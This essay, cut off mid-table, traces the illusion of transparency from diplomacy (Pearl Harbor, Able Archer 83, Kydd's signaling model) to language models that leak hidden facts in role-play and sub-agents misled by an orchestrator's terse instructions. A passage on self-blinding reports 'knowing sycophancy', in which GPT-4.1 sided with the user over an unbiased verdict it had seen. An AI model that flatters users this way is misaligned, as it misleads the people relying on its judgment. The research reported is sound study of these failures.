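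Some officials have managed to keep in mind that the other side doesn't know their intentions, though Butterfield thought it was never possible to do so properly. In 1907 Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the British Foreign Office, wrote that to a foreigner reading the British press, the empire must look like a giant sprawling over the globe with "gouty fingers and toes", screaming whenever anyone came near. Few of his compatriots could believe that others saw them this way. Jervis thought that a flattering self-image made it harder to keep the other side's view in mind. He cited the historian Raymond Sontag's view that relations between Britain and Germany worsened before the First World War partly because the British did not like to think of themselves as selfish and the Germans did not like to think of themselves as aggressive.

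In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982–83), Jervis added that leaders are especially likely to think their intentions are clear when they do not want to expand. But he also found that British and American leaders wrongly thought their firmness was clear. They knew their own outlook so well that they thought it was obvious to everyone, and they made little effort to explain that they would fight on after early defeats. Hitler in 1939 doubted that Britain and France would keep fighting once he had defeated Poland, and many Japanese leaders in 1941 expected the United States to fight a limited war and then settle. Jervis suggested that Franklin Roosevelt could have stressed his country's habit of fighting only unlimited wars. The illusion of transparency can therefore contribute to the wars that the deterrence model describes as well as to spirals of fear.

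### The warning to Pearl Harbor

On November 27, 1941, ten days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington warned General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Officials in Washington meant an attack on American territory from outside, but Short thought they meant sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together so guards could watch them more easily, which also made them easy to hit from the air.

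Jervis took the case from Roberta Wohlstetter's history *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Officials in Washington did not realize how much the commanders in Hawaii saw sabotage as the main danger, and they wrongly believed that Short was receiving the intercepted Japanese diplomatic messages, which showed that a surprise attack was a distinct possibility. Someone who had read the intercepts would naturally take "hostile action" to mean an attack by Japanese forces. Short's misreading was not careless, because he had not seen the intercepts and Army intelligence had sent Hawaii a separate message the same day warning that subversive activities might be expected.

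Sender and receiver were on the same side here, so distrust cannot explain the misunderstanding. The people in Washington could not set aside what they had read, which is the curse of knowledge. When Short replied that he had alerted his command to prevent sabotage, nobody told him he had misunderstood the warning.

Sharing secrets more widely inside a government does not always help officials interpret another state's messages. Roger Hilsman, a State Department official, observed that colleagues who knew about secret American reconnaissance flights over the Soviet Union understood some Soviet statements better than those who did not. Jervis pointed out that the same knowledge could mislead them if they assumed that the Soviet official who wrote a message also knew about the flights.

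### Limits on bombing

In the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to limit the kinds of targets their aircraft attacked. George Quester's *Deterrence Before Hiroshima* (1966), which Jervis cited for hypothesis 6, found that each side knew what limits it was trying to keep and why it had made any apparent exceptions, and wrongly thought this was equally clear to the enemy.

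The German attack on Rotterdam on May 14, 1940 was one of these exceptions. German commanders could regard it as support for troops attacking a defended city, but people in Britain saw that bombers had destroyed the center of a city full of civilians. The next day the British cabinet authorized raids on industrial targets in the Ruhr, though the German breakthrough in France also influenced that decision.

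A state's limits on its attacks are harder for its enemy to infer than for the state to follow. Suppose nine raids hit military targets and a tenth hits a city. The attacker knows why the tenth raid happened and considers it an exception to a rule, but the victim sees only the ten raids and may well conclude that there is no rule.

The enemy could not have seen the limits clearly in any case, because neither air force bombed as accurately as it thought. In August 1941 a British study of aerial photographs found that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. A raid that British planners meant as a strike on a factory might look to Germans like an attack on a town. Jervis used the same episode to support hypothesis 7, which concerns actions that do not turn out as planned. Bad aim and overconfidence about being understood both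 helped to break down the limits, but we cannot tell from this episode how much each contributed.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with Moscow were already very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack under a program called RYaN. During the exercise the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, told his handlers that Moscow had been alarmed.

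Ronald Reagan was surprised to learn that Soviet leaders might be afraid of the United States. In his memoir *An American Life* (1990), he recalled that he had always thought America's deeds must make it clear to anyone that Americans were a moral people who used their power for good. This belief closely matches hypothesis 12. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that somebody ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to do so.

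American intelligence analysts disagreed about how real the fear was. In a May 1984 estimate, analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war and that much of the alarm was propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and criticized that estimate. The board thought the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a "hair trigger". The government declassified the review in 2015.

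Several historians doubt that there was a serious war scare. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) uses archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that Eastern observers followed the exercise calmly and that RYaN was far from ready to work as a warning system. This evidence counts strongly against the popular story that the exercise nearly set off a nuclear war. It is weaker evidence against a longer-lasting Soviet fear of an American first strike, since Soviet leaders are unlikely to have begun building a warning system without some such worry. If they had that fear, Reagan was wrong to assume they knew he would not attack, even if the exercise itself did not alarm them. If they had no such fear and exaggerated their alarm to turn Western publics against the new missiles, his assumption was right.

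### How the mistake changes an estimate of threat

Bayes' rule shows how badly the illusion can mislead an otherwise careful observer. Suppose state A puts the chance that state B is expansionist at 0.4, and thinks an expansionist B would build up its arms with probability 0.9. If B then builds up its arms, A's conclusion should depend on how likely a security-seeking B would be to do the same, which depends on whether B is afraid of A.

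If A assumes that B knows A is peaceful, A will see little reason for a security-seeking B to arm, and may put the probability at 0.1. The buildup is then nine times as likely to come from an expansionist:

(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of 0.86. If A instead realizes that B is frightened and would arm with probability 0.6 even if it wanted only to be safe, the result is different:

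(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.6) = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 0.50. The table adds a case in which A thinks B is equally likely to be afraid or to feel safe. It also shows the estimate after a second buildup, assuming B's fear does not change between the two.

| What A believes about B | Chance that a security-seeking B arms | A's estimate that B is expansionist, after one buildup | After two |
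|---|---|---|---|
| B feels safe | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| B may be afraid or feel safe, with equal chances | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| B is afraid | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The A that ends up nearly certain of B's hostility began with the same suspicion as the others and calculated correctly. It was wrong only about what B thought of A. It could have avoided most of the error without being sure that B was afraid. Assigning an even chance to that possibility lowered the estimate from 0.86 to 0.63.

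If A responds to the first buildup with one of its own, B has more to fear, and a security-seeking B might now arm with probability 0.8. A could then learn very little from another buildup, because an expansionist B would be only slightly more likely to arm. But if A still thinks B feels safe, it will keep treating each new buildup as strong evidence of aggression.

The correction can also go wrong. If B feels safe, 0.86 is the right answer, and A will underestimate the danger if it allows for a fear that B does not have. In the deterrence model, this is the mistake to avoid.

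### Are doubts about intentions reasonable?

Reagan's idea was to tell the Soviets that nobody meant to attack them, but a government planning an attack would say the same thing. Offensive realists, such as the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, argue that states can hardly ever be confident about each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst. On this view, one state doubts another because false assurances are easy to give, and no psychological bias is needed to explain the doubt.

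This explains B's doubt well, but not why A is surprised by it. If any sensible state would distrust A's assurances, a sensible A should expect B to be afraid and allow for that when B arms. The illusion of transparency is a mistake about what B believes, and A can make it whether or not B's belief is reasonable.

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, replied to the offensive realists in a different way. He argued that a peaceful state can prove its intentions by doing something that an expansionist would find too costly. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe his model and test it. Two states each know their own type but not the other's. They choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

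| Outcome for a state | If it is security-seeking | If it is expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Both states cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both states defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Let t be the chance that the other state is security-seeking, which Kydd calls trust. If the states meet only once and a security-seeker expects other security-seekers to cooperate, its expected payoff is 2t − (1 − t) from cooperating and t from defecting, so it cooperates only if t is above one half. Below that level, two states that both want peace will defect.

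Kydd's solution is to have the states meet twice and put less at stake the first time. Let α be the size of the first-round stakes relative to the second. With the payoffs above, and t below one half, cooperation in the first round reveals a security-seeker when

2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t)

If the stakes are below this range, an expansionist will cooperate at first so it can cheat later, when there is more to gain. If the stakes are above the range, even a security-seeker will not take the risk. The range runs from 2/3 to 2 when t is 1/3, but only from 0.2 to 0.25 when t is 0.1. A convincing first step always exists in theory, which contradicts the offensive realists, but when trust is low the step has to be almost exactly the right size.

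In the model, both sides know how much they trust each other, but a government with an illusion of transparency does not know how much the other side trusts it. Suppose A thinks B's trust in it is 1/3 and offers a first step with stakes of 1, which would be about right for that level of trust. If B's trust is really 0.1, B will refuse anything above 0.25, even if B only wants to be safe. A will see B reject what seemed a fair offer and will probably conclude that B is hostile. Governments that overestimate how well others know their intentions are therefore likely to offer first steps that are too large.

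Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, who played the two-round game repeatedly for money. The computer assigned each player a type and told both players the probability that the other was security-seeking, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. Cooperation worked as a signal, as Kydd had predicted. Security-seekers made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest. Players also trusted a cooperative move more when it was riskier.

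Players still cooperated much less than the model predicts. It predicts that two security-seekers will always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes in the experiment. The actual rate never exceeded 54 percent, even when trust was high. In situations where cooperating in the first round made sense, security-seekers defected 43 percent of the time. This cost them money. In one high-trust condition, cooperating earned $0.91 on average and defecting $0.65. The players who defected were also worse at guessing the other player's type, getting it right 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated.

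The results show that people can be too pessimistic about others even when a good signal is available, so distrust isn't only due to assurances being easy to fake. But the results are not evidence for the illusion of transparency, because a security-seeker who thought others could tell she was harmless would expect more cooperation from them and would probably cooperate more herself.

Kai Quek's 2016 experiments come closer, because they compared what senders expected with what receivers did. According to *Professor Kai QUEK*, a University of Hong Kong web page summarizing his research, players with high resolve were more likely to pay a cost to show it, but receivers did not back down as the senders expected. Costly signals do have some effect. Members of the Israeli parliament rated a country's resolve higher after such signals, according to *Research*, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer's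 online list of his papers and abstracts.

### Asking people to take the other side's view

If leaders forget how they look to others, it might help to remind them. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek (2024) tested this in matching survey experiments in China and the United States. Abbe (2026) explains in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College, that respondents considered conflicts in the South China Sea and Hawaii. In both countries, they thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. Chinese respondents saw American intentions much more negatively than Americans saw Chinese ones.

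The researchers asked some respondents to think first about how the other side saw the situation. This increased Americans' support for answering a conciliatory move with another, but Chinese respondents took the American move as a sign of weakness and became more willing to escalate. Someone who is sure that a rival is aggressive will imagine an aggressive mind when asked to take the rival's perspective. In the example of A and B, taking B's perspective helps A only if A imagines that B is afraid.

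The Chinese result probably doesn't come from a general inability to take another person's perspective. In one version of the director task, in which participants must ignore objects their partner cannot see, Chinese students made almost no egocentric errors and American students made many. The difference between the countries may also have changed since the researchers collected their data in 2016. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024, and Abbe suspects that Americans might now respond more like the Chinese respondents did, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

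Bell and Quek (2025) tried four other reminders in the two countries, in early 2020 and mid-2023: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's efforts to be safe can frighten the other. The last is close to Butterfield's argument. None of the four easily reduced the sense of threat.

Perspective-taking has worked somewhat better when people were deciding whether to cooperate than when they were deciding how to respond to a threat. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, by Don Casler and Dylan Groves in the Journal of Politics, describes experiments in which nearly 5,000 Americans judged a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear weapons. Some of them first considered it from the viewpoint of China's or India's leader. On average this made little difference, but support rose considerably among independents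 and moderate Republicans, mainly because they felt more warmly toward the other country. The experiments did not show that they understood it better.

Abbe describes a simulated arms race in Canada. Pairs in which both people were good at taking the other's perspective reached more peaceful outcomes and larger joint gains, while pairs with more empathy, meaning they shared the other's feelings, had fewer peaceful outcomes. These were correlations between people's tendencies and their results, so they do not show that telling negotiators to take the other's perspective would have the same effect.

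Most of this research measures what people decide after trying to see another's view, not whether they saw it correctly. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, measured accuracy directly in a survey of 839 Americans. Half said how dangerous they found either climate change or illegal immigration, and rated nine possible reasons for concern, such as physical harm or financial loss. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would rate the same reasons. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people plausibly give, and compared the results with random guessing.

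People who themselves thought the issue was dangerous did better than chance, but those who did not were no more accurate than random guessing. The second group had evidently tried, because their wrong answers were closer to the truth than random ones, but they had the wrong idea of what worried people were like. Belonging to the same party did not explain the difference, and thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not significantly improve accuracy.

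Like the people who saw no danger, a government that considers itself harmless has to work out why others fear something that does not frighten it. The comparison is rough, since the people in the survey did not have to explain why others were afraid of them. The survey was also easier than diplomacy in some ways, because it involved no enemies or deception and a wide range of answers counted as correct.

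All the survey experiments tested ordinary citizens, but officials conduct diplomacy. This difference may matter less than it seems. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and found that political scientists had overstated how differently the two groups make decisions. However, leaders have intelligence reports and advisers, and can look for information that survey respondents can't get.

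Seeking information about what others think seems to work better than trying to imagine it. In 25 experiments, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley (2018) found that people judged another person's thoughts and feelings more accurately after talking to them, but found no sign that being told to take the person's perspective helped. Rivals may lie when asked, so governments need other sources too. Jervis wrote that one would expect every government to have an office that works out how its adversaries see the world, and noted that the British had tried this in the Second World War with some success. Landau-Wells's results suggest that such an office should include some people who find their own government's actions threatening.

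## Whether language models can set aside what only they know

Two experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about whether language models have the curse of knowledge. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot found no evidence of it in OpenAI's GPT-5, in a paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Seven months later, *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) found it in all 11 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) in its main experiments.

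Yongsatianchot gave language models Birch and Bloom's puzzle, in which a girl leaves her violin in the blue one of four containers and it is then moved. GPT-5 put the chance that she would look in the blue container at about 100 percent, whether or not the prompt revealed the new location. People in the original experiment gave 59 to 71 percent. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse, but their errors differed from people's. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12 to 35 percent, apparently because it worked out where the violin might be without accounting for the girl's belief. GPT-4o gave it 43 percent when the prompt did not reveal the new location and about 77 percent when it did, whereas the curse of knowledge would have lowered the figure.

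Zhang had 11 models speak as characters in games. A character might overhear two mechanics talking in Spanish, which she does not understand. The model writing her lines receives the Spanish sentence and can translate it, but it should answer as someone who cannot. The models often revealed what was said, at a rate 67 percentage points above a guessing baseline when the character did not know the language and 72 points above it when she could not hear the speech.

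### Measuring a leak with twin scenes

A character who mentions the right object may only have guessed it, so Zhang wrote each scene in two versions that differ only in one hidden fact. In one scene, the model plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented coastal town. The prompt describes Mira and records one event, in which Alex says the glove is in the church. A flag marks the speech as inaudible to Mira. In the other version, Alex says the broom is in the stairwell. In both, a companion asks Mira what information she got about the item and its location.

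In the first scene, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B replied that Mira had heard Alex mention the glove in the church, "though he wasn't speaking to me directly". In the twin scene, it gave the same reply with the broom and the stairwell. The scenes differed only in a sentence that Mira could not hear, so the model must have used that sentence.

A program checks each reply for the object or place in its own scene, and for those in the twin. The score is:

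net use = share of replies that name their own scene's fact − share that name the twin's fact

If a model always guessed the church, it would be right in one scene and name the twin's fact in the other, so its net use would be zero. The two replies about Mira score 100 points because each names its own scene's fact and not the twin's.

Zhang also changed the flag so that Mira could hear Alex, and checked that the model then reported the glove. Without this control, a model could get a perfect score by never revealing anything. When Zhang asked in a separate prompt whether Mira had heard the speech, Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered no.

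Most models usually passed this last check. Ten of the 11 correctly stated whether the character understood the language in at least 87 percent of scenes, yet their net use in those scenes was still 68 points. For inaudible speech, two models often misread the flag, which accounts for part of their leaks. Sometimes a model acknowledged what its character couldn't know and used it in the same reply. One character said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying", and then mentioned the parking lot.

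In a second set of scenes with invented characters, net use was 61 points for actions the character could not see and 72 for private messages to someone else. The hidden facts also affected what characters did, as well as what they said. When four models chose which of two places a character would search, moving the hidden object from one place to the other changed the choice by 49 to 63 points. This test resembles the violin puzzle, except that the model decides where the character goes instead of estimating how likely the character is to search each place.

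### Which models leak, and when

Zhang ran six proprietary models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. The table shows net use in percentage points when the companion asked what was said. This question produced more leaks than the others, so the average for the 11 open-weight models is higher in the table than the 67 and 72 points above.

| Model | Unknown language | Inaudible speech |
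|---|---|---|
| 11 open-weight models, average | 82 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Five of the six proprietary models leaked little or nothing while still reporting about 99 percent of what their characters were allowed to know. These results therefore conflict less with Yongsatianchot's than they appear to. GPT-5 solved the violin puzzle, and GPT-6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, leaked almost none of the secrets. The high rates came from different models, which were tested on a different task.

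Larger models still leak. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 at 9 billion. In the Gemma-4 family, it rose from 13 points in the smallest model to 70 in the 12-billion-parameter model, then fell to 46 in the largest. Very small models may leak less only because they understand less of the foreign speech.

The layout of the prompt mattered a lot for some models. Gemma-4-31B did not leak inaudible speech in one format, but its net use rose to 62 points when Zhang changed only how the prompt recorded the state of the scene. Qwen3.8-27B went from 9 to 68 points when only the character description changed. Changing four features of the prompt together also raised net use in two proprietary models, from 0 to 21 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. A good score in one format is therefore weak evidence about how a model will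 behave in another.

Thinking mode gave mixed results. Across seven open-weight models, it made no difference on average when the character did not know the language, but it lowered net use of inaudible speech by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B fell from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash leaked more foreign speech with thinking on, and sometimes reasoned that the character did not know the language but then revealed what was said in its reply. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26 points to 3 when Zhang raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

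Proprietary models may still have trouble setting aside knowledge from their training rather than the prompt. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 play survey respondents who had never heard of certain obscure products, ingredients and organizations. They paired each real item with an invented one that had a similar name, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". When the prompt said that the respondent had never heard of a real item, the two models that the researchers questioned never claimed to know it, in 96 questions each. Yet the simulated respondents rated real items that had a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale.

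Part of that difference may come from the names, since a person who knew neither item might also prefer the one that sounds real. Lee and colleagues had no human respondents for comparison. Names are a less likely explanation for the household chemicals, where the models rated hazardous real products 0.57 points below their invented counterparts and harmless real products 0.29 points above theirs.

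### Stating a boundary and keeping it

A model can correctly answer whether Mira heard Alex but wrongly predict what Mira will say, even though both answers depend on what Mira knows. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measures this gap as a model's accuracy on questions about a mental state minus its accuracy on questions that require using that state, for example to predict behavior. A gap near zero can also mean that the model is equally bad at both.

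The model can find the answer to the question about Mira's hearing in the flag, because the question makes clear what to look for. When the companion asks Mira what she learned, the request doesn't mention hearing. The model has to recognize that the flag limits what it may write and leave out the one sentence in the prompt that would answer the companion.

The director task shows the same gap in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine models pictures of a table with colored blocks, one of them hidden from a director on the far side. Without written reasoning, the models correctly named the blocks the director could see 71 percent of the time. When the director asked for, say, the largest block, they moved the right one only 12 percent of the time and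 usually chose the hidden one. The task had only 12 scenes, and one model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, got them all right. Asking the models which blocks the director could see before asking for the move raised the accuracy of their moves to 59 percent.

Asking first can also make models' choices worse. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, October 2026) compared pairs of prompts that were identical except that one asked what the director could see. Adding the question made six GPT models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, choose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often. Without the question, five of the six chose it at most 7 percent of the time.

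Guo and colleagues think that after answering the first question, about the director's view, a model takes "Which number will you move?" to be about its own view. Rewording this as "Which number does the director want you to move?" lowered choices of the hidden block by 12 to 76 points. The reasoning of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, also fits this explanation. The model looked for the largest block in its own view in 39 percent of its reasoning texts after the first question, compared with 12 percent without that question.

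The prompt had left open whether the director knew about the hidden block or could be referring to it. When Guo and colleagues added that the director neither knew about unseen blocks nor referred to them, the models described the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block in fewer than 1 percent of replies. Many of the earlier choices may therefore have been reasonable answers to an ambiguous request. It is unclear why asking first helped in one study and hurt in the other. The prompts and pictures differed, and the models Guo and colleagues tested reasoned before answering, while those Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested did not.

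This criticism applies less to the role-playing experiments. Zhang asked in a separate prompt whether the character could hear or understand the speech, so the question could not have influenced the character's reply. Zhang also tested adding a sentence that stated outright that the character did not speak the language. This lowered net use by 33 points, but six of the 11 models still leaked at 39 points or more.

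### How a scene looks from the other side

The evidence for a curse of knowledge is weaker in a harder visual task, working out how something looks from another position. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) tested 103 models with a photograph of a toy monkey sitting behind a card printed with characters such as "81". The models chose what the monkey saw from four options. They picked the camera's view 76 percent of the time and the answer marked correct 9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

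Most of the models were open and already dated by then, and many could not have solved the problem even if they had tried to take the monkey's view. A subset of 24 models recognized that the monkey's view differed from the camera's in 90 percent of answers, but got only 26 percent right when the task was simply to rotate the characters. Because accuracy on the full task was even lower, Wang and colleagues concluded that models cannot combine the two skills. But average accuracy on rotation was so close to chance that most of the models had little rotation skill to combine.

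The answer key is also doubtful. It gives "p" as the monkey's view of a "d", which would be right if the card lay flat between two viewers. The card in the photographs stands upright, so the monkey would see a blank back or, if the ink showed through, a mirror image, "b". Choosing the camera's view is still a mistake for most of the cards, but the options often didn't include the answer a model would reach by reasoning correctly about the photograph.

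### Models that do not notice their own ignorance

In all these tasks the model has more information than the person whose view it must take. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, also tested the reverse case, in which the model may be missing something. The models played a text game with a teammate and two opponents. The players watch objects go into containers, and some leave the room while others move things around. At the end, one player must name the contents of a container to earn a point. Before that, the model can ask another player what is inside or tell another player, losing half a point either way, or it can pass without losing anything.

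If the teammate must answer and was out of the room when someone switched the objects, the model should tell the teammate. If the model must answer and was out of the room while others stayed inside, it should ask, because the contents may have changed. Always choosing the same action would be right half the time. Ackerman tested 28 models, and without thinking mode none did notably better than that at tracking its own knowledge, although recent ones matched people at tracking the teammate's. The ten people who played did about equally well at both.

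Two controls show the source of the difficulty. The table gives the average accuracy, with thinking mode off, of models that had at least partly succeeded at the game.

| Task | Model's own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an action after reading the story | 53% | 89% |
| Choose an action from a list of what each player knows | 92% | 98% |
| Answer a question about what a player knows | 62% | 95% |

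The models could choose the right action once the prompt listed what everyone knew, so they understood the rules. But they could not reliably work out from the story that they might be out of date, even when asked directly.

The story may explain some of this difference. It describes what the teammate missed, because the model's character was there to see it, but it cannot describe what the model's character missed. The model's only clue is that its character left the room, and it must infer from this that something may have happened that is not in its context window. However, people usually made the same inference from the same text. Thinking mode closed the gap for the best models.

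Without thinking mode, models also tended to share too much. They paid to give their teammate information the teammate already had, and they gave opponents correct answers. An illusion of transparency would have made them share too little.

### Keeping the information out

Instructions to disregard information work poorly. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each decision with the one the same model made when the prompt did not mention race or gender. This is a better standard than psychologists usually have, because nobody can make a person forget a fact and decide again.

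Mentioning race and gender changed GPT-4.1's odds of saying yes by a typical factor of 47 (e^3.85). The factor is this large partly because the model is often nearly certain, and going from 99.9 to 99.999 percent multiplies the odds by 100. Telling the model to ignore the information raised the factor to about 100, and asking it to answer as if it did not know raised the factor to about 10,000. These instructions reduced the average preference for some groups over others, but they moved individual decisions further from those the model made without the information.

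Christian and Mazor then added a version of the case without race or gender to the same conversation, which still contained the original, and told the model to consider only the new version. The systematic preferences disappeared, but the decisions remained further from the blind ones than when the model received no instruction.

Self-blinding worked. In this method, the model sends the case to a fresh copy of itself without the biasing details and reads the copy's answer. When Christian and Mazor supplied properly edited cases, both models mostly accepted the copy's decision and no longer significantly favored any group. The models were less reliable when they wrote the requests themselves. When told to disregard race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24 to 35 percent of cases, and it sometimes left in a "he" or "she". The models also sometimes left out the question itself, as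 if the copy could see the conversation.

Self-blinding helped less when a user described a quarrel and asked who was right. GPT-4.1 accepted the blind copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when it favored the user and 76 percent of the time when it did not. Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy, meaning that the model flatters the user despite having seen an unbiased answer. The difference could also arise if the model gave some weight to both the copy's verdict and the user's side.

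Zhang's most reliable remedy is similar, but the game does the editing. The game already records who can hear, see and understand what, so a program can remove whatever the character can't access before the model sees the prompt. Instead of a hidden action, the model might read only that Alex appears to put something away. This cut average net use across the 11 models from 61 points to zero, with no loss of permitted information. Deleting the whole event also stopped the leaks, but characters then mentioned the part they could have noticed in only 32 percent of replies, compared with 100 percent under the edited version.

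The program needs correct records, which are not always available outside a game. As a fallback, Zhang asked models to list what the character could perceive and then answer from that list. This reduced leaks by about 65 percent. The method worked for models that wrote an accurate list and failed for those that put the secret on it.

### Why models fail to set knowledge aside

Language models' errors do not closely resemble people's, though they would be expected to if models had simply inherited the curse of knowledge from human writing. GPT-5 did not show the bias in the task that Birch and Bloom designed to reveal it, and GPT-4o's errors were in the opposite direction. The role-playing leaks are far larger than the effect people show in the violin puzzle, but the tasks are too different to compare directly, and Zhang did not ask people to play the same characters.

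Familiarity with published experiments could explain why GPT-5 did so well on the violin puzzle. When Yongsatianchot asked it to predict how people would answer, 46 to 62 percent of its reasoning texts mentioned research findings, although the studies it referred to typically used two containers. The mention of human participants may have prompted these references, so they do not show that GPT-5 relied on those studies when it solved the puzzle itself. Models can also succeed without a familiar story. In Ackerman's new game, they correctly answered 99.7 percent of questions about a teammate's false belief without thinking mode.

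Difficulty in suppressing text already in the context window would explain more of the results, including why models leak facts even when they can state the boundaries meant to protect them, and why a redacted copy of a case does not cancel the effect of the original. The success of Zhang's filter adds little support, because a model cannot leak a fact it never received, whatever the cause of the leaks. The survey experiment also suggests that the problem extends to knowledge from training. Gemma-4-31B kept a secret perfectly in one layout but revealed it in most replies in another, so it can hold information back but does not reliably recognize when it should. A general inability to suppress text would not explain that difference.

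Zhang suggests that models learned this habit from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes things the characters fail to notice. When models wrote the character's line as the scene's author, they leaked almost as much as when they played the character, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, the habit may come from post-training that rewards models for answering questions. Leaks were most common when the companion asked what had been said, and Ackerman's models told other players things they had no reason to tell. Running Zhang's scenes on the same model before and after post-training would help separate the two explanations, because a habit learned from fiction should be present before post-training.

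## What gets lost when AI agents do not share a context window

In the role-playing experiments, the model's context window held a fact that its character was not supposed to know. When two agents divide a job, the problem is usually instead that the agent doing the work has too little in its window, because it sees only what the other agent wrote down.

Developers often build such systems around an orchestrator, an agent that deals with the user, plans the work and hands parts of it to sub-agents. The orchestrator may have read the user's request, several files and a long series of error messages before it writes an instruction of a few sentences. The sub-agent reads the instruction in a fresh context window, does the work and returns an answer, which is often all the orchestrator sees of that work. Splitting a job this way keeps each context short, which lowers computing costs and can avoid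 the loss of accuracy that often comes with very long inputs. But an instruction that makes perfect sense to its writer can still mislead its reader, as Washington's warning to Pearl Harbor did.

The two agents are often copies of one model. They learned the same facts and habits in training, but neither has any record of what the other has read since the job began. Human colleagues, by contrast, have different educations but both remember yesterday's meeting. An orchestrator doesn't need to explain a common file format to a copy of itself, but it does need to say which format this customer uses.

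### One delegation, step by step

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models build AI programs for businesses. An orchestrator interviews a simulated customer, explores the customer's data and passes the programming to a coding sub-agent, which sees only the orchestrator's written request. In one task, the program has to check documents for violations of company policy.

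The orchestrator, Claude Opus 4.8, had instructions saying that each document would arrive as a record with three fields, with the document itself in "file_data". Its request to the sub-agent mentioned an optional list of files and added, "The document text is whatever is in the input". That sentence is true and sufficient for anyone who has seen the format, but the sub-agent had not seen it and had to guess the field's name. It wrote code that looked for fields called "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished program never read the attached documents and scored 0.37 out of 1. In another attempt at the same task, the orchestrator told the sub-agent to decode the "file data", and that program scored 0.50.

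### Three ways to lose a fact

A sender may never have had the fact the receiver needed, perhaps because it did not ask the customer. It may have had the fact and left it out, as Opus 4.8 did with the field's name. Or it may have passed the fact on, and the receiver misused it. An ambiguous instruction counts as an omission because it leaves out the information that would have made its meaning clear.

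Only an omission can be evidence of an illusion of transparency, and only if the sender expected the receiver to understand without the missing detail. A sender that lost track of the detail in a long context, or cut it to save space, has not overestimated how well the receiver would understand.

Srivastava and colleagues sorted failures this way across 292 programs built by seven models. They looked at two details that are easy to trace because they have exact names: the field that holds an attached file, and the fields the program's reply must contain.

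| What the program got wrong | Orchestrator never had it | Had it and left it out | Passed it on, sub-agent misused it |
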